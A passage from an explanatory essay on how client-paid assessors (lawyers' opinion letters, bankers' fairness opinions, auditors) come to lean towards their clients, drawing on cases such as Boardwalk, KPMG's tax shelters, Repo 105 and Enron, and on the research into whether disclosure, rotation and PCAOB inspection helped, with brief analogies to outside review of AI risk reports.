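In the 2025 appeal, Loews argued that the agreement set only one condition, a written opinion that the general partner found acceptable. If so, Skadden's advice would settle the matter and the first opinion would not have to be honest. Traynor called this "an unacceptable end run" around an earlier case, *Williams v. Energy Transfer*, which required a lawyer in this position to apply independent expertise to the facts in good faith. The opinion was meant to give the public investors some protection, which a dishonest opinion could not do.

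Skadden's second opinion could not supply the missing opinion about rates, because it answered a different question. Skadden advised that the general partner's owner could reasonably find the Baker Botts opinion acceptable, and said expressly that it had not analysed whether the pipelines' rates would suffer. No honest adviser had told anyone that they would. Skadden's advice could show that the general partner had relied on a lawyer, which was enough to shield it from damages. An outside reviewer of an AI risk report would be in much the same position as Skadden if the developer asked only whether the report's conclusion was reasonable to reach. METR went further in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report and judged whether the argument supported the conclusion.

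The court also said that a lawyer writing such a letter owes a "fair and objective opinion". The phrase comes from the *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary of American law, where it applies to evaluations that a lawyer prepares for somebody other than the client. Traynor saw no reason not to apply it to an opinion written for a client if the opinion affects the finances of outsiders who have no part in the process. This standard makes the opinion writer somewhat less like the advocate in the Arthur Young case and more like the auditor, although the client still chooses and pays the lawyer.

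### Tax shelters sold with an opinion attached

The Boardwalk opinion was written for a single deal, but around 2000, accounting and law firms were selling tax shelters in bulk, each with an opinion letter for the buyer. KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, sold a shelter in which wealthy clients took out complex loans that created large tax losses on paper but put little of their money at risk.

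These letters were useful even to a client who expected the shelter to fail. US law typically adds a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax when a taxpayer underpays by a wide margin. Taxpayers could often avoid this penalty if they had relied in good faith on professional advice that the shelter would more likely than not succeed. A client who used a shelter to avoid $10 million in tax could therefore hope that the letter would save them a $2 million penalty if the tax authorities rejected the shelter.

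Courts reject transactions whose only real purpose is to save tax, so the letters assumed that the client reasonably hoped to make a profit. The promoters drafted standard statements saying so, and clients signed them. KPMG wrote one opinion and often arranged another from Brown & Wood, a New York law firm that became part of Sidley Austin in 2001. A US Senate investigation in 2003 found that the two firms had worked together on letters they presented as independent, so the second letter mostly repeated the first.

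Penalties were at first too small to deter firms. In 1998, a KPMG tax partner argued against registering one tax shelter with the government, although the law seemed to require it. He calculated that an average sale would earn the firm $360,000 in fees and expose it to a penalty of at most $31,000.

Prosecutors later changed that calculation. In 2005 KPMG admitted to fraud and agreed to pay $456 million to avoid trial. R. J. Ruble, the Brown & Wood partner behind many of the letters, went to prison. Jenkens & Gilchrist, a Texas law firm, had sold shelters through its Chicago office for fees tied to the size of the tax loss. In 2007 it agreed to pay a $76 million penalty and closed. Paul Daugerdas, who ran its shelter business, received a 15-year sentence in 2014. But a judge dismissed the charges against 13 former KPMG employees because the government had pressed the firm to stop paying their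 legal fees.

The US Treasury also tried to improve the letters themselves. Rules it issued in December 2004 required advisers who wrote certain tax opinions to look into the relevant facts, avoid unreasonable assumptions, address every significant tax issue and explain how the law applied. Opinions used to market a shelter had to disclose that fact and tell readers to seek independent advice. Advisers could avoid many of the requirements by stating that the client could not use their advice as protection against penalties, so they put that disclaimer on almost every email, even those unrelated to shelters. The Treasury withdrew the rules in 2014 after concluding that they were burdensome and did little to improve the advice. It replaced them with a general duty to make reasonable assumptions and reasonable efforts to find the facts.

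### Repo 105

A client can also misuse an opinion that is correct. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, borrowed heavily through repos, in which a bank sells securities and agrees to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat a repo as a loan, so the securities and the debt both stay on the balance sheet. In deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received and recorded the deals as sales. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before a quarter ended, and borrowed again soon after.

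To do this, Lehman needed a legal opinion that the transfer of the securities was a sale. It could not find an American law firm that would give one under US law. Linklaters, a London firm, had given Lehman's European arm an opinion that such a transfer was a sale under English law, so Lehman moved securities from its American businesses to London and did the deals there. At the end of May 2008, the deals kept about $50 billion off Lehman's balance sheet, so its reported net leverage, roughly the ratio of its assets to its capital, was 12.1 instead of 13.9.

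Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, described all this in 2010 but did not say that Linklaters had got English law wrong. Linklaters said it knew of nothing that would justify criticism of its opinions. Lehman had misled investors by failing to tell them about the deals, and the letter did not address what Lehman should tell them. This differed from ordinary opinion shopping because Lehman got its favourable answer by changing the country whose law applied as well as the lawyer. An AI developer could similarly use an accurate report that a model failed one set of tests to support a much broader claim about safety.

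### What held opinion writers back

Lawsuits and prosecutions show how opinions go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often. When a law firm refuses to give an opinion, the deal is usually dropped quietly and nobody sues. A contrived opinion can also escape notice if events happen to bear it out. Had FERC adopted its proposal and ruled against the pipelines on deferred taxes, the Baker Botts letter might have looked far-sighted, and Wagner's doubts might never have become public.

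Professional custom did have some effect. Skadden kept to its policy on material adverse effects even when its client was furious, and no American firm would give Lehman the opinion it wanted. At Baker Botts, senior partners questioned whether the firm should give such an opinion at all, but eventually approved it. Custom slowed these clients down, but a client needs only one firm willing to give the opinion, or one country whose law allows it.

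Lawyers who specialise in legal opinions also have a reason to protect the value of those opinions. Past, present and incoming leaders of their professional groups filed a brief in the Boardwalk case supporting the trial judge's view that opinions must be fair and objective. *The Latest Bandera Decision*, a summary written for these lawyers, advises caution about making a deal depend on an opinion from a client's own lawyer, who may later face pressure to give or withhold it. *Williams* shows the pressure to withhold. The buyer in a merger no longer wanted the deal, and its lawyers then concluded that they could not give a tax opinion the merger required. The courts accepted that the lawyers had acted in good faith, but their refusal also suited their client.

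Lawyers faced a weaker threat of being sued than one might expect. American lawyers generally owe a duty of care only to their clients and to people they invite to rely on their work, and the people harmed by an opinion are often neither. The Boardwalk investors sued the partnership, its general partner and other Loews companies, but not Baker Botts. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1994, investors have also been unable to sue advisers merely for helping a company commit securities fraud. Shelter buyers were better placed to sue because they were clients, and many won settlements from their advisers.

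Prison sentences and ruinous penalties are harder to ignore, but they came years after the shelters were sold and depended on proof of fraud. In 2004 Congress acted more directly by raising the penalty for a promoter who fails to report the most suspect kinds of shelter to at least half of the promoter's income from them. The calculation that KPMG's partner made in 1998 would now give a very different result. Clients had bought friendly opinions for protection against penalties, and the same law removed that protection in many shelter cases if the opinion's author had helped to sell the shelter, had taken money from a promoter or would earn more if the tax benefits held up.

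## Do bankers' fairness opinions lean towards the deal, and has disclosure helped?

A fairness opinion is a letter, usually two to four pages long, in which an investment bank calls a takeover price fair. In the 2000s it cost $500,000 to $750,000 on average (Berger, Geoffroy and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?*). The bank has often also advised on the deal, for a much larger fee that it receives only if the deal closes. In one example, the bank received $1 million for the opinion and about $43 million for the advice.

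The bank commits itself to very little in a fairness opinion. It does not claim that the price is the best available or that selling is wiser than the company's other options (Calomiris and Hitscherich, 2005, *Banker Fees and Acquisition Premia for Targets in Cash Tender Offers*). It relies on management's information without verifying it, and it does not advise shareholders whether to accept.

Boards came to want these letters because of *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving a sale of the company after two hours' consideration. The court required directors to inform themselves properly, but it did not require a fairness opinion. Because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, though, a bank's letter became the obvious precaution.

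The ruling's measured effect is smaller than its reputation suggests. Bowers and Latham (2004), in *Value of Fairness Opinions in US Mergers and Acquisitions, 1980-2003*, found that buyers became more likely to obtain opinions after 1985 but found no significant change among companies being sold, even though Trans Union was one. Their data may have missed many opinions, since they recorded one for only 31% of sellers, whereas Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, found that 80% of sellers and 37% of buyers had one between 1994 and 2003.

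### How an unfair price becomes a fair one

Banks value companies in several ways, and no rule requires them to prefer one. In a discounted-cash-flow valuation, the bank forecasts the cash a company will produce and reduces each future year's cash using a discount rate, the yearly return investors would demand for the risk.

Suppose a company with no debt should produce $60 million in cash next year, and that this should grow by 3% a year for ever. At a discount rate of 9%, the company is worth

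next year's cash / (discount rate − growth rate) = 60 / (0.09 − 0.03) = $1,000 million.

An offer of $900 million is therefore 10% too low. If the bank uses a discount rate of 10% instead, the company is worth $857 million and the same offer looks generous. Cutting the growth rate from 3% to 2% has the same effect.

| Value of the company ($ million) | Growth of 2% | Growth of 2.5% | Growth of 3% |
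|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate of 9% | 857 | 923 | 1,000 |
| Discount rate of 9.5% | 800 | 857 | 923 |
| Discount rate of 10% | 750 | 800 | 857 |

Nobody can prove that 9% is right and 10% wrong, and the bank does not have to choose between them. If it reports the whole range in the table, it can call any price from $750 million to $1,000 million fair.

Real ranges are similarly wide. Duff & Phelps, a firm that sells fairness opinions, reported average ranges in *In Defense of Fairness Opinions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017). In deals worth $10 billion or more, the discounted-cash-flow ranges averaged 78% to 106% of the offer, and they were wider in smaller deals. The firm considers this narrow enough to be useful to a board, but a bank with that range could also have said that an offer 20% lower was fair.

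Wide ranges may suit the boards that commission them. In Ohta's game-theoretic model in *The Fairness Opinion Puzzle*, the width depends partly on the board's private incentives and on how much more it knows than its shareholders.

### Valuations that carry information and still lean

A bank that wants a deal to close has to lean towards a low valuation of the target when it advises the seller's board, because that makes the offer look generous. When it advises the buyer's board, it has to lean towards a high valuation, which helps the board justify the price.

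*Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?* (Cain and Denis, 2010) compared valuations by buyers' and sellers' banks in mergers between 1998 and 2005, and found that buyers' banks were more optimistic. Matthew Cain's *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers* found that buyers' banks valued targets significantly above the offer on average, while sellers' banks were about right. Part of the gap could be honest, because a company can be worth more to a buyer who expects to cut costs than it is on its own, but Cain regards it as bias. In the University of Notre Dame's *Contrary to popular belief, investment banks do add value to M&As* (2012), he adds that sellers' banks' valuations were too low by some measures.

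These valuations still gave investors new information. Cain also found that when a seller's bank valued the company well above the offer, the buyer's shares tended to do better once the opinion became public. Investors apparently concluded that the buyer was getting a bargain. Cain compares the banks to stock analysts, whose ratings are slightly too high but still rank companies usefully. Readers can correct for this kind of bias if they know its usual size and have many opinions to compare, but a reader with a single AI risk report has neither advantage.

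The accuracy of a bank's valuation is hard to test once a takeover goes through, because nobody can observe what the target would have been worth alone. In *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, Shaffer avoided this problem by studying a small group of deals that collapsed unexpectedly, usually because of regulators, after the banks had published their valuations. Among these companies, those with higher valuations later earned better returns for their shareholders, even after allowing for the lost premium (the amount by which the offer exceeded the earlier share price). The valuations contained information that the share price did not yet reflect, perhaps because the banks had access to private information.

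Shaffer also tested whether banks fit their valuations to the price already agreed. He estimated the discount rate that each valuation from 2006 to 2016 should have used and measured how far the bank's rate differed from it. When the premium was 5 percentage points lower, banks set the discount rate about 0.1 points higher. That lowered a typical valuation by about 1.5% of the earlier share price, so the banks made up roughly 30% of the shortfall through this one assumption. The test can't detect a bank that adjusts the growth rate instead, so the total bias may be larger.

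Kisgen and colleagues found that an opinion for the seller made no difference to the deal's outcome. Buyers who obtained one paid lower premiums, which suggests that the opinion helped them negotiate. Yet buyers with an opinion had 2.3% lower share returns around the announcement. One explanation is that boards buy opinions for legal cover when they expect trouble, so investors treat the purchase as a warning.

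If doubtful deals attract more fairness opinions, simply comparing deals with and without them can make opinions look harmful even when they help. Liu (2015) corrected for this in a sample from 1996 to 2011 and found that opinions benefited shareholders of both the buyer and the target. Such corrections depend on hard-to-check assumptions about why boards seek opinions.

### Is the contingent fee to blame?

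Critics usually blame banks' lean towards the deal on fees that they receive only if it closes. Bloomberg Law Reports (2011) put such fees at 0.2 to 1% of the price paid for the shares, enough for one completed deal to make up for several that fail. Defenders reply that a percentage fee gives a seller's bank a reason to push for a higher price.

A fee set as a percentage of the sale price gives the bank a reason to seek a higher price, but only a weak one. Suppose a company worth $400 million on its own receives an offer of $500 million, and its bank will earn 1% of the price if the deal closes. Holding out for $550 million could raise the bank's fee from $5 million to $5.5 million, but the bank would get nothing if the buyer walked away. The bank therefore gains from holding out only if the chance of losing the deal is below about 9%. The shareholders would still own a company worth $400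 million if the deal failed, so they gain from holding out if that chance is below about 33%. If the offer were below $400 million, the shareholders would be better off with no deal, but the bank would still gain from closing it.

Despite these incentives, researchers have found little evidence of harm. Calomiris and Hitscherich studied 170 friendly cash takeovers completed between 1994 and 2002. If contingent fees led banks to approve poor offers, sellers whose banks had more of their fee guaranteed should have received higher premiums. Instead, the average premium was 59% where the whole fee depended on closing and 51% where the guaranteed share was highest. Part of that gap arose because a higher price increases the contingent part of the fee and so shrinks the guaranteed share. Correcting for this raised the 51% to 56%, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The bank's earlier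 business with the buyer made no detectable difference either.

The study could have missed a large effect, however. Judging by the spread of premiums, the corrected comparison is consistent with guaranteed fees raising the premium by as much as 13 percentage points. Even in the group with the highest guaranteed share, an average of 58% of the bank's fee depended on the deal closing, so the study mostly compared banks with a large stake in the deal to banks with a somewhat smaller one. It also left out management buyouts, in which a company's own managers are the buyers and the conflict of interest is sharpest.

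Other studies also found no link to contingent fees. Cain found that the fees were unrelated to the optimism of buyers' banks, and Cain and Denis found the same for accuracy, although top-ranked banks were more accurate than others. *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Makhija and Narayanan, 2007) found that shareholders of both buyers and sellers marked down deals in which the advisers had also written the fairness opinion, though less so when the adviser had a good reputation. Whether the advisory fee was contingent appeared to make no difference.

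Unfavourable opinions almost never appear. Defenders of the banks say this is because a banker who cannot call a price fair warns the board before it votes, and the board then renegotiates or drops the deal. New York City's bar association told regulators that this happens far more often than outsiders realise. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, just as they can't count the legal opinions that law firms refuse to give.

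### When the client fears a lawsuit

Legal risk that falls on the client can make an opinion lean further towards the deal. The evidence comes from a study by Imperatore, Pundrich, Verdi and Yost, which Yost summarises in *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation*. Shareholders who oppose a merger can ask a judge to value their shares and receive that amount instead of the agreed price, a remedy called appraisal. In 2007 a Delaware ruling and a change in state law made appraisal safer and more rewarding for shareholders. By 2013–2015 nearly one in three Delaware companies being sold faced an appraisal claim.

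A low valuation protects the board in such a dispute because it makes the agreed price look generous. The researchers compared Delaware companies with those incorporated elsewhere, before and after 2007. They looked at discounted-cash-flow valuations and at valuations based on similar companies. A bank can lower the second kind by choosing cheaper companies for the comparison. Relative to companies elsewhere, the ratio of cash-flow value to deal price fell by 5.2% in Delaware, and a measure of how highly the comparison companies were priced fell by 16.2%.

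Valuations returned to roughly their old level after court rulings in late 2015 and early 2016 reduced the legal risk. A company's worth should depend very little on how easily its shareholders can sue, so this reversal is strong evidence that banks had been adjusting their valuations to protect their clients. The adjustment was larger in management buyouts and in sales that the chief executive negotiated without an independent committee of the board.

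The low valuations seem to have discouraged appraisal petitions, which rose by 7.0% among Delaware companies whose banks chose lower-valued comparisons and by 11.4% among the others. Shareholders may have received less as a result. Premiums in Delaware rose by about 3.1% overall after 2007, but they fell slightly where the bank had chosen lower-valued comparisons.

### What the disclosure rule changed

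FINRA, which regulates US securities firms and is funded by them, has required banks to disclose conflicts in their fairness opinions since December 2007. A bank must disclose any contingent fee, any paid relationships with either side during the previous two years, and whether it independently verified the information the company gave it. FINRA also requires banks to have written procedures for approving opinions. If a bank uses an internal committee, some of the people who approve the opinion must come from outside the deal team.

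The rule does not require the bank to disclose the amount of its fee, according to Cooley's *SEC approves FINRA rule 2290 regarding fairness opinions*, which uses the rule's original number. A reader could learn that the advisory fee is contingent without learning that it is 43 times the fee for the opinion. The SEC asks companies for the amounts, but only in some kinds of deal.

Berger and colleagues scored how fully the filings for 741 deals announced between 2000 and 2015 described the banks' conflicts of interest. Before FINRA's rule, the SEC required companies to disclose these conflicts in mergers that needed a shareholder vote, but not in tender offers, in which the buyer purchases shares directly from their holders. FINRA's rule covered both, so tender offers then had one regulator and mergers had two. Disclosure was more frequent and more detailed with one regulator than with none,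 but adding a second made it worse. It worsened more in months when the SEC was busy, which suggests that the SEC left some of the work to FINRA.

FINRA did little visible enforcement of its rule. Berger and colleagues cite research by Tuch, who found that between January 2008 and June 2013 FINRA did not censure any investment banker over a merger. This is probably not because every banker complied, since two prominent Delaware cases about conflicted bankers, *Del Monte* and *El Paso*, fell within that period.

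Fuller disclosure also doesn't necessarily make an opinion more honest. The valuations of Delaware companies moved further in their boards' favour after 2007, while FINRA's rule was in force. The rule applied to banks in every state, so it can't explain why Delaware differed, but it evidently didn't prevent the shift. The shareholders in Makhija and Narayanan's study were already discounting conflicted opinions before the rule began, so it may have given large investors little new information. In laboratory experiments, disclosure sometimes led advisers to exaggerate more.

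### Rural/Metro and the second opinion

Delaware's courts were harsher than FINRA. In 2011 the investment bank RBC Capital Markets advised the board of Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, on its sale to the private equity firm Warburg Pincus, while lobbying Warburg for a role in financing the purchase. According to LexPlug's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis*, the directors approved the sale hours after receiving RBC's valuation, not knowing that the bank had manipulated it or had lobbied Warburg at the last minute.

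Vice Chancellor Laster, who later tried the Boardwalk case, held RBC liable for helping the directors to breach their duties and ordered it to pay about $76 million. The state's Supreme Court upheld his judgment in *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Joanna Jervis* (2015). The company's charter protected the directors from damages but not the bank, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Joanna Jervis* explains. By contrast, Oesterle wrote in the early 1990s, in *Fairness Opinions as Magic Pieces of Paper*, that no banker had paid any money for giving a contrived opinion.

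Unlike the appraisal claims, this kind of liability falls on the assessor. But its reach is narrow, because shareholders must prove that the adviser acted knowingly, as Skadden (2016) stresses. A banker who sincerely comes to share the client's view of the price therefore faces little risk of liability.

Criticism from a judge may have helped somewhat, even without damages. Shaffer found that in the later years of his sample, banks became less inclined to fit their discount rates to the deal price. He thinks this was probably a response to *Southern Peru*, in which a Delaware judge criticised Goldman Sachs for a valuation constructed after the fact. Unlike disclosure, the ruling showed banks that a judge might examine how they had reached their figures.

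Boards can also buy a second opinion from a bank that earns a fixed fee whether or not the deal closes. Mercer Capital's *Second Fairness Opinions* recommends this when the main adviser's contingent fee casts doubt on its opinion, though Mercer Capital sells such opinions itself. Kisgen and colleagues found that buyers with opinions from several advisers paid even lower premiums, which gives the recommendation some indirect support but does not isolate the effect of a fixed fee. A second adviser is not always enough. Rural/Metro had one, Moelis, which settled with the shareholders before trial.

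Even when the fee is fixed, the client chooses the bank, supplies the forecasts and may have more work to offer. The studies found no link between contingent fees and bias, which suggests that these other ties may matter more, although few of the banks studied had no financial stake in the deal. The studies also cannot show how much less biased the opinions would be if someone else chose the bank, because in ordinary takeovers the client almost always does.

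## Did the rules on auditor independence make audits more honest?

Since 2002, US law has imposed rules on auditors that the banks writing fairness opinions never faced, although companies still choose and pay their auditors. There is good evidence that one of these rules, public inspection, improved audits. The evidence for the others is weaker, and companies kept shopping for favorable audit opinions after all the rules were in force.

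### Enron's auditor

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Arthur Andersen had audited it for about 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s, so it was partly checking its own work. It also billed $5.7 million for advice on partnership deals that it then had to audit.

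The two companies' staff were also close. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen, and Andersen employees worked permanently in Enron's building. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron's work.

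Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left the client paying but changed much else.

| | Before the act | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Other services | An SEC rule of 2000 barred some | A longer list of bans, including designing the client's financial systems and doing its internal audits. The client's audit committee must approve the rest, such as tax advice |
| Partner rotation | The lead partner moved on after seven years, under the profession's own rule | Five years, for the lead partner and the partner who reviews the work |
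| Staff moves | No waiting period in law | A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit in the past year |
| Hiring the auditor | Usually management, in practice | A committee of independent directors |
| Checking the auditor | Another audit firm | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) |

Peer review had not worked well. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report around the time Enron collapsed. The PCAOB replaced peer review for auditors of listed companies. This nonprofit body, which the SEC supervises, registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and can fine or ban auditors.

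### Banning consulting

If consulting fees make auditors lenient, auditors who earn a lot from consulting should issue fewer going-concern opinions, which warn of substantial doubt that the client can stay in business over the next year. These warnings can push down the client's share price and make borrowing harder. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between consulting fees and going-concern opinions. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, a study of manufacturers in financial trouble, found none either. Manufacturers that paid more for the audit itself received more warnings, perhaps because troubled companies take longer to audit.

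Another group of researchers used a different measure and reached the opposite conclusion. *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports their finding that auditors with large consulting fees were more likely to tolerate earnings management, in which a company adjusts its estimates to reach a desired profit. Later studies have disputed this finding, but it and the earlier one could both be right, because an auditor who withholds a going-concern warning may be sued if the company fails, whereas a slightly optimistic estimate of bad debts seldom comes to light.

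Going-concern opinions are also an imperfect measure of honesty. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia compared going-concern opinions and other measures of audit quality with the PCAOB's inspection findings on individual audits. Audits that ended in a going-concern warning were more likely to be deficient. Some auditors may use the warning to protect themselves when they have done too little work.

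Critics of the bans argue that consulting teaches an auditor useful things about the client. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found some support for this. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax services were less likely to have to correct their accounts later. They found no significant link for systems design or internal auditing, two of the services that Congress banned. Congress therefore seems to have been right not to ban tax advice, but the harm it meant to prevent by banning the other two services is hard to find in the data.

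These studies compared clients that bought more consulting from their auditors with clients that bought less, but all of the clients were paying for an audit. Enron paid Andersen $25 million a year for its audit alone, so a ban on consulting would still have left Andersen with a financial incentive to please Enron.

### Changing the partner or the firm

A new audit partner has no past judgements to defend, and the old one may be more careful if somebody else will soon see the files. The evidence for these benefits is mixed. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used PCAOB data on American partners and found no decline in audit quality over a partner's term, and little improvement when a new one took over. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used data on the corrections that auditors in China demanded before accounts were published, and found that auditors demanded more of them in the departing partner's last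 year and the new partner's first.

An audit firm that rotates its partners still has the same client and the same fees to lose. Since 2016 the European Union has gone further by requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, although member states may allow up to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms share it. Italy has required rotation since 1975. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new firms there charged 16% less than normal in their first year while working 17% more hours, then charged more than normal in later years. The quality of the audited profit figures was lower in a new firm's first three years than later on, which supports the objection that rotation loses the previous firm's knowledge of the client. The study compares early and late years under the same rule, so it can't show how Italian audits would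 have turned out without rotation.

The PCAOB raised the idea of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically in 2011. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a requirement, and the board dropped the idea.

There is less evidence on the one-year wait before an auditor can take a senior finance job at a client. Menon and Williams (2004) found that companies with former partners of their audit firm as senior officers reported profits that were harder to explain by cash flows and other ordinary causes. The wait may help, but a former partner's friendships at the firm and knowledge of its audit methods can easily last more than a year.

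### Companies still shop for opinions

Early American studies compared the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one. They found no general improvement and concluded that opinion shopping was futile. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, improved on this by asking what opinion a company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors.

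He uses a company's finances and its previous opinion to estimate the chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor, and the chance if it hires a new one. British companies tended to dismiss their auditor when, by these estimates, an unfavourable opinion was more likely from that auditor than from a new one.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, repeated the test on American companies between 1996 and 1998, with 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which the company kept its auditor. New auditors were more lenient than existing ones with companies that had received a bad opinion the year before, and harsher with companies that had received a clean one. Companies could exploit this difference, and Lennox classed 142 of the dismissals (17%) as opinion shopping. Switching cut these companies' estimated chance of an unfavourable opinion by 18 percentage points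 on average, but raised it by 1.7 points for the other 686. Averaged over all 828, the cut was less than 2 points, which explains why the earlier studies had missed the effect. The 17% is only an estimate, because the method counts any dismissal that lowered the company's chance of an unfavourable opinion, even if the real motive was a lower fee.

Boards' audit committees seem to have noticed the shopping, though they then had less power over the choice of auditor. They approved 38% of the shopping dismissals and 65% of the others. Independent directors were also more likely to leave a committee that had disapproved of a shopping dismissal, either because managers removed them or because they did not want to be involved. Congress therefore had some reason to hope that giving these committees the decision would stop the shopping.

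Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, applied Lennox's test to 30,333 annual reports from after the reform, including 2,524 changes of auditor, and found that companies were still shopping for favourable opinions. They also asked whether these companies wanted an honest second view or a more pliable auditor. Companies that had switched to get a better opinion later had to correct their accounts more often than others, and they paid their new auditors more. Both results suggest they wanted pliable auditors, although the new auditors might also have charged more because the clients were risky.

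A later study by the same researchers covered some 3,560 companies that were losing money or running short of cash. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) reports that 57% of them shopped for an opinion, though this includes companies that kept a lenient auditor. Of the shoppers, 16% received a going-concern warning, compared with 28% of the rest. Part of that gap arises because the study defines shoppers by the opinion they could expect. The stronger evidence comes from the 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy. Among these, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion beforehand, compared with 19% of the others.

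Opinion shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, then returned to its earlier level. Andersen's collapse and the arrival of inspectors may have frightened auditors at first, and they may then have relaxed. Companies can also shop for opinions without changing audit firms. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017) found in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* that some companies avoided going-concern warnings by moving to another office of the same firm.

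An audit committee is still part of the client. As Choi and colleagues point out, a company can appoint committee members who will readily support the auditor its managers prefer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of management than an audit committee, which can pick the auditor, but the Trust can't pick the reviewer itself.

### Public inspection

The strongest objection to any claim about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is that its parts took effect at the same time. The conference paper *Blind Spots* explains that American data alone can't isolate the effect of inspection for this reason, and because every US auditor of a listed company became subject to it. Auditors were also reacting to Enron and to Andersen's collapse. But some foreign auditors were not inspected, and small American firms were inspected at different times, so researchers could separate the effect of inspection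 from that of the other changes.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors, but some governments refused to allow inspections. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect more often gave going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients engaged in less earnings management. The two groups of auditors had not differed before inspections began, so a lasting difference between the countries can't explain the gap, though another change at about the same time in only one group could. The gap also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

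Inspection also seems to change an audit firm's general habits. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. Audits of these companies improved after their auditor's first inspection, and by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone.

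*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) tested whether investors trusted audited figures more after inspections of audit firms began. If they did, the same surprise in a company's profits should move its share price further. Share prices responded almost 20% more strongly, so a surprise that used to move a price by 5% would now move it by nearly 6%. Small audit firms received their first inspections over three years, when few other parts of the act were taking effect. The researchers compared firms already inspected with firms still waiting and found an increase there too. The increase was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, as it would have been if companies were only trying to repair the damage from Enron. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the study. The results show that investors trusted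 the figures more, but they don't directly show that the figures were more honest.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of companies' financial controls, auditors began to judge more clients' controls inadequate. These judgments were generally correct, so the auditors had not just become stricter with everyone. Audit fees also rose.

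### What a deficiency rate measures

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its headline figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), this share fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives the 2025 rates as 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG, compared with 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms. The PCAOB put the rate for all the firms it inspected at 39% in 2024.

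None of these figures measures how often accounts are false, because an audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) found three deficient audits out of 64. In one of them, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that parts of the client's business used to record revenue. The inspectors did not classify any of the three as having an incorrect opinion. They often can't tell whether accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the client's public statements but have no direct access to the client's books or managers.

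The rate does not describe a firm's typical audit either. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, inspectors picked 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random, and they examined only part of each. All three deficient audits came from the risky group. The 12 random audits had no deficiencies, but a sample of that size would show none about 5% of the time even if 22% of all Deloitte's audits were deficient (0.78 to the twelfth power).

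Changes in the deficiency rate over time are also hard to interpret, because the rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that the Big Four's improvement was too sudden to be plausible. By his calculation, it would happen by chance once in 14,000 times, and earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17% rather than 8%. He suspects the PCAOB's new board, or the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed. He admits this is speculation, and the law keeps the drafts secret. Preliminary findings in 2025 had already shown an improvement before the new board took office. This is some evidence against his suspicion, but it doesn't explain why the improvement was so large.

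### KPMG and Wirecard

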